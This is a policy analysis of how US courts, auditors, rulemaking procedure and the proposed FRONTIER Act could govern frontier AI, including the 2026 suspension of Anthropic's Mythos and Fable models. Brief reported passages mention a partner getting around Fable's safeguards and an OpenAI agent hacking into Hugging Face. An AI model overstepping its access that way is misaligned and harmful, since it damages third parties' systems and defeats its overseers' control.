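Courts can check much of an expert agency's work, even though judges know less about AI models than regulators do, and regulators know less than developers. When a US agency makes a rule, a court asks whether it considered the evidence, dealt with important objections and gave reasons that fit its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because of a flaw that judges could see without engineering expertise. The agency had concluded that drivers would detach the belts, but never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

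The same kind of review could catch an AI regulator that ignored its own test results or copied a developer's threshold without explaining why. It would rarely reveal that a well-explained test was a poor one, because courts defer most when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. Companies can also challenge strict rules more easily than citizens can challenge weak ones, because a company can easily show that a rule costs it money, while a citizen may have trouble proving the personal injury that federal courts require. Judges usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, but they can order it to take a specific step that a statute requires. A court can therefore enforce a firm deadline for publishing results much more easily than an instruction to publish them "as appropriate".

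Auditors can test factual claims without matching the industry's expertise. GAO did this in 2002, when it asked manufacturers about the sales forecast used to justify looser supercomputer controls. An AI auditor could ask whether the regulator had read the unredacted reports, whether its staff had worked for the companies they were judging, and whether anyone had repeated the developers' tests.

Even a small number of repeat tests can be useful. Suppose that a developer reports 40 results and that 4 of them are wrong. If the regulator picks 8 at random and repeats them, the chance of finding at least one error is

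1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

Repeating 16 would raise the chance to about 88%. The figures are invented, and the calculation is correct only if a repeated test always exposes a mistake. But a developer that can't predict which results the regulator will check has good reason to report all of them accurately.

Random checks can't find a danger that the developer never tested for. Someone has to know which tests are missing, and most of the people who might know work for the developers. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI accepts that companies should inform the rules but argues that government must set them. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It also wants the government to provide the first independent checks, because a private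 market for them does not yet exist. A public body would then have to hire some of the same specialists as the companies, and keep them when an administration dislikes what they find.

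## Can agencies make rules quickly without shutting out the public?

Even an agency that hires and keeps good specialists has to turn what they learn into rules that bind companies. US law normally requires the agency to consult the public first, which improves many rules but slows all of them. Agencies have several lawful ways to go faster, most of which postpone public comment until after the agency has issued the rule. Agencies often never publish a response to those comments.

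### From proposal to binding rule

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the ordinary procedure for making rules, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposed rule. Anyone may then send written comments. The Act sets no length for the comment period, but Executive Order 12866 calls for at least 60 days in most cases.

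The agency then publishes the final rule with an explanation. The Act requires only a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, but in practice these explanations are long and detailed, as Squillace (2024) describes in *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking*. This is partly because the agency has to answer significant comments. The Supreme Court confirmed this duty in 2015, in a passage quoted by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 2021), which advises agencies on procedure. A single letter showing that a required safety test doesn't work may need a longer answer than a thousand identical emails calling a threshold too low.

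The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews a significant rule twice, before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. It checks the rule against the law, the President's priorities and other agencies' plans.

A rule generally takes effect 30 days after it is published. The period is 60 days for a major rule, which usually means one with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Congress can use that time to reject the rule. Anyone the rule injures can also sue, and a court can suspend the rule during the case or set it aside at the end. Litigation can go on for decades. Squillace cites the rules defining which waters the Clean Water Act protects, which have reached the Supreme Court four times, and the question is still not settled.

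### What comments change, and who sends them

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 offices at 10 agencies, and almost all the offices reported that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. However, the offices were describing their own work, and the survey summary doesn't show how large the changes were or who had asked for them.

The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted but not in the direction other commenters wanted. That doesn't prove favouritism, since businesses may have sent better evidence. It is also hard to establish who comments. GAO found in 2019 that agencies posted commenters' identities so inconsistently that readers could be misled about who had sent a comment,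 or how many people had.

Frontier AI is likely to make the imbalance worse. The rules would cover few companies, and those companies hold most of the test results that would make a comment persuasive. Their comments could be very useful, because a developer may know that a proposed test is easy to cheat on. Everyone else can comment too, but they may have little evidence to offer unless the agency publishes its own. The agency's written response to comments helps by letting outsiders see which arguments it accepted.

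### The FRONTIER Act's first 180 days

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the second would govern how private verifiers are licensed. The third would define when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. The U.S. House text requires all three to follow section 553.

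The timetable below assumes that the agency takes 45 days to draft the proposals, allows 60 days for comments, and takes 40 days to answer them and revise. The two columns differ only in how long the White House takes. In the first it takes 15 days for the proposals and 20 for the final rules, and in the second it takes the full 90 days each time.

| Step | Quick White House review | Full White House review |
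|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The agency finishes drafting | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| The agency publishes the proposals | Day 60 | Day 135 |
| The comment period closes | Day 120 | Day 195 |
| The agency finishes its answers and final text | Day 160 | Day 235 |
| The agency publishes the final rules | Day 180 | Day 325 |
| The rules take effect, if they are major | Day 240 | Day 385 |

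With quick reviews, the agency meets its deadline on the last day. With full reviews, the deadline passes before the comment period ends. The executive order limits a second review to 45 days if nothing material has changed, but the agency would still publish on day 280, 100 days late.

Drafting would probably be the first stage to fall behind schedule, because the new office would have to find its staff in the same 45 days. The licensing rules would be the hardest to write, because they must cover conflicts of interest, applications, grounds for revoking a licence, minimum requirements for assessments and a secure way to submit reports. The criteria for changes to models and frameworks would take less work. The bill doesn't require the agency to issue all three sets together, so it could publish those criteria early.

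Some of the developers' duties would start whether or not the rules were ready. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it within a year of enactment. In the slower column, the minimum requirements for those frameworks take effect 20 days after that deadline. Companies would have to write their frameworks from the statute's list of contents, then perhaps revise them almost immediately. The duty to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model has no delayed start. As the bill is worded, it would apply immediately, up to six months before the criteria for a substantial change were due.

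Private verification would start much later. Very large developers would not need a verifier until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. If the first such licence came 90 days after the rules took effect, the requirement would begin 695 days after enactment in the quicker case and 840 days (about two years and four months) after enactment in the slower one.

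The bill adds another wait for changes to the coverage thresholds: they can't take effect until 180 days after they are published in final form. This delay does little harm to the public while the thresholds can only go up, because it keeps existing duties in place for longer. But if Congress let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold, as some supporters of the bill want, newly dangerous models would stay outside the law for six months after the final change was published.

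### Five faster routes

| Route | When the law allows it | How courts respond to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory deadline | Congress names a date for the rule | They can order a late agency to act |
| Direct final rule | The rule is so minor that asking for comments first is unnecessary | They can set aside a rule that was not minor |
| Good cause exception | Notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | They can set the rule aside |
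| Interim final rule | Usually good cause, with comments taken after the agency issues the rule | They can set it aside, but are less likely to if a proper final rule follows |
| Express authority | A statute lets the agency take comments afterwards | They can set aside whatever goes beyond the authority |

Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a deadline alone isn't good cause for skipping public comment, though one so tight that the agency couldn't take comments and still meet it might be. Congress sets deadlines often, and if each of them cancelled public comment, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it, would lose much of its force. An agency could also create its own emergency by doing nothing for months and then announcing that it had run out of time. The Act itself says that later statutes change its requirements only when they do so expressly.

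Agencies sometimes argue that a deadline gives them good cause to skip notice and comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined 92 major rules for which agencies had claimed good cause, and in 36 of them the agency cited a deadline. The Under Secretary would have only a weak version of this argument under the FRONTIER Act, because the section that sets the 180-day deadlines also requires notice and comment. Congress can write an exception for short deadlines, as it did in the Social Security Act, which lets health officials skip the proposal for certain Medicare rules when a statute gives them less than 150 days.

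### When an agency may skip the proposal

Section 553 has exceptions, so an AI agency bound by it could still claim good cause to skip notice and comment in a real emergency. One ground for good cause is that notice and comment is impracticable, meaning it would stop the agency from doing its job in time. The Coast Guard relied on this in 2024 to close part of a bay for an air show it had heard about only three months earlier. Another ground is that comment is unnecessary, either because the rule is routine and of little consequence to anyone or because Congress has left the agency no choice about what to write.

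The public interest ground applies only when consulting the public first would defeat the purpose of the rule, for example by letting traders profit from advance notice of a financial regulation. An AI agency might argue that proposing a limit on releases would lead developers to rush out models before the limit applied, but it would need some evidence that they were likely to do so.

Squillace recounts that many courts have said the good cause exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to use it for what the agency called a technical amendment to a rule on materials contaminated with toxic chemicals. The amendment greatly expanded the number of businesses the rule covered, and the agency had shown neither a threat to health nor an emergency. According to the Congressional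 Research Service (2025), an agency must document a threat in its record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) reports that federal courts disagree about the proper standard.

Two pandemic cases suggest that an agency's evidence matters a great deal when it issues a rule without first proposing it. In October 2020 the Trump administration tightened the rules for skilled-worker visas this way, arguing that Covid-19 had put American jobs at risk. A federal judge ruled against the administration that December because the connection to the pandemic was too weak, as American Action Forum's *Interim Final Rules* describes. In 2022, however, the Supreme Court allowed an interim rule requiring staff at federally funded health facilities to be vaccinated. The government had found that acting before the winter flu season would save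 lives.

By this standard, an AI agency couldn't skip public comment just because models improve quickly. Models are always improving quickly, so that reason would let the agency skip comment on every rule. A documented finding that a released model gave working instructions for a dangerous pathogen would be a much better reason.

Skipping the proposal doesn't guarantee speed either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department used the exception to issue an interim rule on drilling safety. The rule came out 177 days after the explosion, almost as long as the FRONTIER Act allows for the entire notice-and-comment process.

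### Direct and interim final rules

A direct final rule suits corrections and other changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency publishes the rule with a future effective date and invites comments, usually for 30 days. If anyone sends a significant objection, the agency withdraws the rule and can start again with an ordinary proposal. Agencies rarely use this method for major rules. GAO counted 12 such uses between January 2013 and January 2025. The Energy Department issued 11 of those rules under a special statute, and none of the 12 was withdrawn because of an objection.

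Direct final rulemaking can leave people unsure when to sue. In September 2019 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a direct final rule on infant bath seats, to take effect on 22 December. A civil liberties group objected in October. The commission didn't reply until the following February, when it said the objection was not significant because it didn't concern safety. An expectant mother sued two weeks later. A federal appeals court dismissed her case because the statute allowed only 60 days from the rule's first publication. Her right to sue had expired in November, before the rule took effect and before the commission had said whether the objection would stop it. Squillace calls this inherently unfair. Congress could avoid the problem by starting the filing period when the agency confirms the rule.

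An agency can put an interim final rule into effect at once and take comments afterwards. It is then supposed to consider the comments and publish a final version. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't mention interim rules, so an agency normally still needs good cause or some other exemption to use one. The Supreme Court cast doubt on that need in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), a case about religious and moral exemptions from a requirement that health insurance cover contraception. The agencies had issued interim rules, taken comments and then issued final rules. The Court held that the request for comments in the interim rules met the Act's requirements, and did not decide whether the agencies had good cause.

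Squillace thinks the Court made a mistake, because on that reading an agency could put any rule into force before taking comments. An AI agency would be unwise to depend on the decision until courts have settled what it means. If a court finds that an agency lacked good cause, it usually nullifies the rule. The Congressional Research Service says courts are less likely to do so if the agency has since taken comments and replaced the rule, and may then dismiss the challenge as moot. This gives an agency a practical reason to take comments and issue a replacement even after the first rule is in force.

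Congress can remove the uncertainty by expressly authorising interim rules. In 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to issue rules for pandemic loans without regard to the usual notice requirements. The agency issued 30 interim rules for the programme, and 14 relied on that kind of authority alone.

A law on chemical plants is a closer precedent for AI safety. In October 2006, Congress, worried about terrorist attacks, gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim security rules for high-risk plants. The statute did not require a formal proposal, but the department still released a draft for public comment that December. It published the interim rule in April 2007, roughly on deadline.

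### How often agencies answer afterwards

A 2012 GAO study found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. GAO looked closely at 123 of these rules and found that agencies had asked for comments on 77. By mid-2012, they had neither published a follow-up rule nor answered any comments on 26 of the 77. People had commented on at least 15 of those 26. One of the unanswered rules, which defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance reform, had drawn 4,627 comments.

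Those figures slightly overstate the problem. Officials said that 4,100 of the comments on the insurance rule concerned a single point and that comments had informed later guidance. About 70% of the 123 rules involved paying out federal money, such as disaster aid, where the recipients gained from speed. The study therefore offers less evidence about rules that impose safety duties on companies.

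More recently, agencies have asked for comments more often but still left many rules unfinished. GAO's 2026 study found that agencies issued 116 major interim rules without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, citing good cause for 71% of them. They asked for comments on all but one. They later replaced 52 with final rules, and for 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. The other 64 interim rules had no later final rule.

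Some of the 64 unfinished rules may not have needed a final version, because the pandemic loan programme was temporary. But even if all 30 of the programme's rules were among the 64, agencies would still have left 34 of the remaining 86 unfinished, or about 40%. In a broader count, the think tank American Action Forum found that by December 2020 agencies had not replaced 852 of the 1,392 significant interim rules issued since late 1993, or 61%. Older rules were no more likely to have been replaced than newer ones, so the agencies were not simply running late.

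In 2012 GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to answer these comments. The office did not think guidance would help much. It now says agencies should respond, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

A serious AI accident would probably lead agencies to issue more interim rules. Stanley's *Skipping Notice and Comment Over Time* found no clear trend in the use of these rules from 1994 to 2021, but it found increases after national crises. Agencies issued an average of 62 a year from 1998 to 2000 and 80 a year from 2001 to 2003, after the September 11 attacks. Officials dealing with an emergency have good reasons to act before taking comments, but they are also likely to be too busy to answer them afterward.

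### Two sets of chip rules

The US government has already used interim rules to control AI hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed versions for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits by using slower connections between chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical limits to cover those versions too.

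The 2023 document was also an interim final rule. It took effect on 17 November, a month before comments closed on 18 December, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023). It addressed comments on part of the 2022 rule, according to its BIS summary, so companies got answers, but only after about a year. This was workable for a regulator trying to keep up with chip designers, but the loophole still stayed open for most of a year after Nvidia's redesign.

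The AI Diffusion rule went further. BIS issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule extended chip controls to most of the world and added controls on the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed AI models. It also set security requirements for storing advanced chips. The rule took legal effect immediately, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that companies did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. BIS delayed a few provisions for a year.

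The public therefore had 120 days to respond before most of the rule took effect, twice as long as a typical comment period. By 17 May the official record of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) showed 67 comments. These can hardly have decided the outcome, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before the comment period closed, that it was dropping the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By then, companies had spent four months preparing for requirements, most of which had not yet taken effect.

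An AI safety agency couldn't simply copy this approach. Section 553 exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export rules from both notice and comment and ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS took comments on its chip rules, but it generally didn't have to. A rule about how American companies test models before selling them to Americans would have no such exemption unless Congress created one.

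### Making a fast rule answerable

ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies take comments for at least 30 days, and in most cases 60, after issuing an interim rule. They should then publish a new final rule that answers every significant comment and keeps, changes or withdraws the interim one. ACUS also encourages agencies to consult before they act, for example by holding listening sessions. But its recommendations don't bind agencies, and this one sets no deadline for the final rule beyond "as expeditiously as possible."

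Congress could set a deadline for finalising interim rules. A 2007 law required the Department of Homeland Security to issue an interim rule on screening air cargo and to finalise it within a set time. The department issued the interim rule in September 2009 and the final rule in August 2011. It removed two provisions in response to comments, which lowered the cost of the rule. Two years is slow by the standards of AI, but the process gave companies an answer and a better rule.

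Another proposal, from American Action Forum, is that each interim rule should lapse after a set period, such as three years, unless the agency has finalised it. *Comment from Government Member Alex Goodenough on Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking* (Goodenough, 2024) gave the White House budget office's view that an expiry date was unnecessary. But agencies never replace a high share of their interim rules, which suggests that they need some kind of pressure to do so. Three years would be too long, though, for a frontier AI rule that names particular tests.

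Expiry poses a risk for safety rules, however, because an administration that disliked a rule could get rid of it by missing the deadline for the final rule, without explaining itself or answering comments. Companies that expected this might put off complying. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a basic duty into the statute, such as testing models and publishing the results, that would remain if the detailed rule lapsed. It could also let people who had commented sue to enforce the deadline, so that a delay would bring a court order before the rule expired.

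The safeguards should also cover repeal. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing regulations they considered unlawful, wherever the good cause exception allowed it. If an agency could make an AI rule quickly and a later administration could repeal it the same way, the public might have no say in either decision.

A duty to answer comments may still achieve little if the agency has already made up its mind. When comments arrive after a rule takes effect, officials have already defended it in public and companies have spent money complying with it. A developer that has built a laboratory around the required test may even oppose a switch to a better one. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (2016) notes that lawyers have long argued about this practice of taking comments afterward.

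GAO's 2012 study gives limited support to the objection that people have less influence when they comment after a rule takes effect. When agencies followed up on 51 rules already in force, they changed the text of 31, most often because of comments. But many of these agencies had chosen to follow up, perhaps because they were already more open to changes. Agencies changed 40% of all 77 rules on which they had asked for comments. There is no matching figure for ordinary proposals, so it is hard to say how much influence people lose by commenting late.

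Congress could avoid much of that loss by requiring a gap between an interim rule's publication and the day it takes effect. It could amend the FRONTIER Act to allow interim rules, keep the 60-day wait for major rules and have the agency take comments during that wait. Even with a full 90-day White House review, the agency could publish the interim rules on day 135, within its deadline. Comments would close on day 195, when the rules took effect, and the agency could fix an obvious mistake before then. On the same assumptions as before, it could publish its responses to comments and the final rules by day 325. The interim rules would bind developers 190 days earlier than rules made through ordinary notice and comment with full reviews, and large developers would have the final text 40 days before they had to publish their frameworks.

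## What happens when government acts by order instead of by rule?

An agency has to publish even an interim rule, and the rule applies to every company that fits its terms, whereas an order can be private and can name a single company. In 2026 the US government had no statute on frontier models, so it used an executive order, a confidential letter and a request to deal with the models that worried it. By August, officials had a real say over when leading developers could release their strongest models, although Congress had never voted to give them one.

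### The June letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and it put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

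The 30-day period runs before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Press reports often misdescribed it as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have a model to themselves.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.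 The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

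In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and it planned to restore access on 1 July.

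### A request and an unpublished framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said the government had asked for this. The company also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, it had no formal decision to appeal.

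Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to invited companies on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026; Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). People at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios.

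People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Various officials conduct the reviews, so no single office is responsible for them. In September Axios reported that the White House still planned to keep the framework secret.

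### The case for acting at once

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

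If Sacks was right about the danger, even a few weeks to write an interim rule would have been too long. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. That is a coherent reason for a short suspension.

The government also had few legal tools. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticizes the secrecy but accepts that Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Some of the administration's opponents also think the government needs such a power. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before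 the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June letter was much broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere.

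Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for restricting people such as a Canadian lawyer or a French student.

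Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

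The government could have pointed out that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Rozenshtein adds that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyber weapon, and he calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, though, some justices would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting such a broad power, unless the national security purpose persuaded them otherwise.

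An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### The case against the letter

Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the technique it had reviewed consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Outsiders could not tell which account was right because the government had not published its evidence.

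Critics also asked why the government had restricted only one company, when it reportedly planned no similar controls for other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. None of this proves the motive was political, but without published criteria the government had no good way to show it wasn't. Conner gives the example of a President who lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other.

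On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the export statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. The Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

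The two sides agreed more than their tone suggested. Transformer thinks a licensing regime might be necessary, but objects to an arbitrary one imposed after release. Anthropic wants any power to block models to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on a more basic level that export controls work only where there is a physical item to track.

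### How the episode scores on legitimacy

The administration had some input legitimacy. Voters elected Trump, Lutnick answers to him, and Congress passed the export law that Lutnick used. But Congress wrote that law in 2018 to control exports, and the vote did not settle whether Americans could use a commercial AI model. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order, so his voters had little reason to expect tighter control over model releases.

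Presidential control is supposed to let voters know whom to blame, but they can't judge a review whose criteria they haven't seen. Some companies saw a draft of the framework and sent back changes, while others did not know enough to decide whether to join, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

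The process was the weakest part of the government's action. The government gave Anthropic no hearing, published no standard and took no public comments. Export law also exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. When members of Congress raised the letter with the Secretary who had signed it, even they had to rely on press accounts and outside experts to describe it.

The administration's best argument is that it got results. It acted within days of the launch, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The 18 days offline were a modest disruption if the flaw was as serious as Sacks said. But if Anthropic was right, security teams lost a useful tool while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

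Restricting American models could also push customers towards models that the US government does not review. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models reached about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The framework excludes open models. It also has no process for public incident reporting, which critics objected to after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

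### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce express power to suspend or restrict one developer's model. The power would cover training and internal use as well as release. To use it, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", under the bill's general definition of catastrophe.

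In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer would normally get notice, a hearing of its objections and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order.

The timetable below assumes that the developer applies for a formal hearing on the last permitted day, that the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, and that a final order follows immediately.

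| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision; a final order replaces the provisional one |
| 130 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

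Without a final order, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that came sooner. The Secretary could issue another provisional order over the same activity only if the facts were materially different. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need a new finding based on current facts each time.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order would also need a written statement of facts and reasons. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could set the order aside if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

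The bill also requires the Secretary to lift an order once the developer has met its stated conditions or the risk has passed. The Secretary would report to the committees at least twice a year on the use of these powers. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

### What would have been different in June

Under this procedure, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger to Anthropic and state what would end the suspension. Anthropic could have tested the government's evidence at a hearing instead of disputing it in press statements. Four committees would have received the order by 15 June, three days before the House members wrote to ask about it. The Secretary could also have restricted only certain users or uses, which might have kept Fable running for everyone else.

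Under the bill, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. Officials could not choose a more convenient law instead, and a developer facing any other kind of restriction on that ground could sue immediately.

That protection depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick relied in his letter on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same and deny that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the decision. The bill would also do little about a request like the one to OpenAI. A court could declare the request improper, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue.

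### What the bill would leave unsolved

The long wait for judicial review is a serious weakness. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. An 18-day suspension like Anthropic's would therefore have ended before the company could bring any other challenge. If no final order followed, it might never be able to bring one.

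A developer might argue that this delay violates the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to an AI model's answers.

The public might also learn little about a provisional order, even though the bill would let the company see the evidence against it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but a provisional order could take effect and lapse without public notice. Members of the four committees might talk about it, but much of what they received could be in a classified annex.

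The required finding is easier to make than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely for years. The definition also doesn't clearly settle the argument at the centre of the June dispute. It covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which favours a developer whose competitors' models give the same help. But its exception for public information applies only to information from sources other than foundation models, such as Fable and GPT-5.5.

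Much would depend on the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official, and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published applicable methods, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to treat similar models alike, although a court reviewing a final order could ask why the Secretary had singled out one company.

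A Secretary could protect a favoured company by doing nothing. If a private verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. No other federal official could act on the basis of that risk, because section 8 would be the only route.

Congress could fix some of these problems without slowing the first response. It could let a judge review a provisional order as soon as it takes effect, and require the Secretary to publish a redacted version within a week. Conner also wants Congress to consider giving itself the power to override restrictions. The simplest remedy for neglect would be to set a deadline for the Secretary to answer each verifier's warning in writing, with signed reasons for any refusal to act and a copy to the committees.

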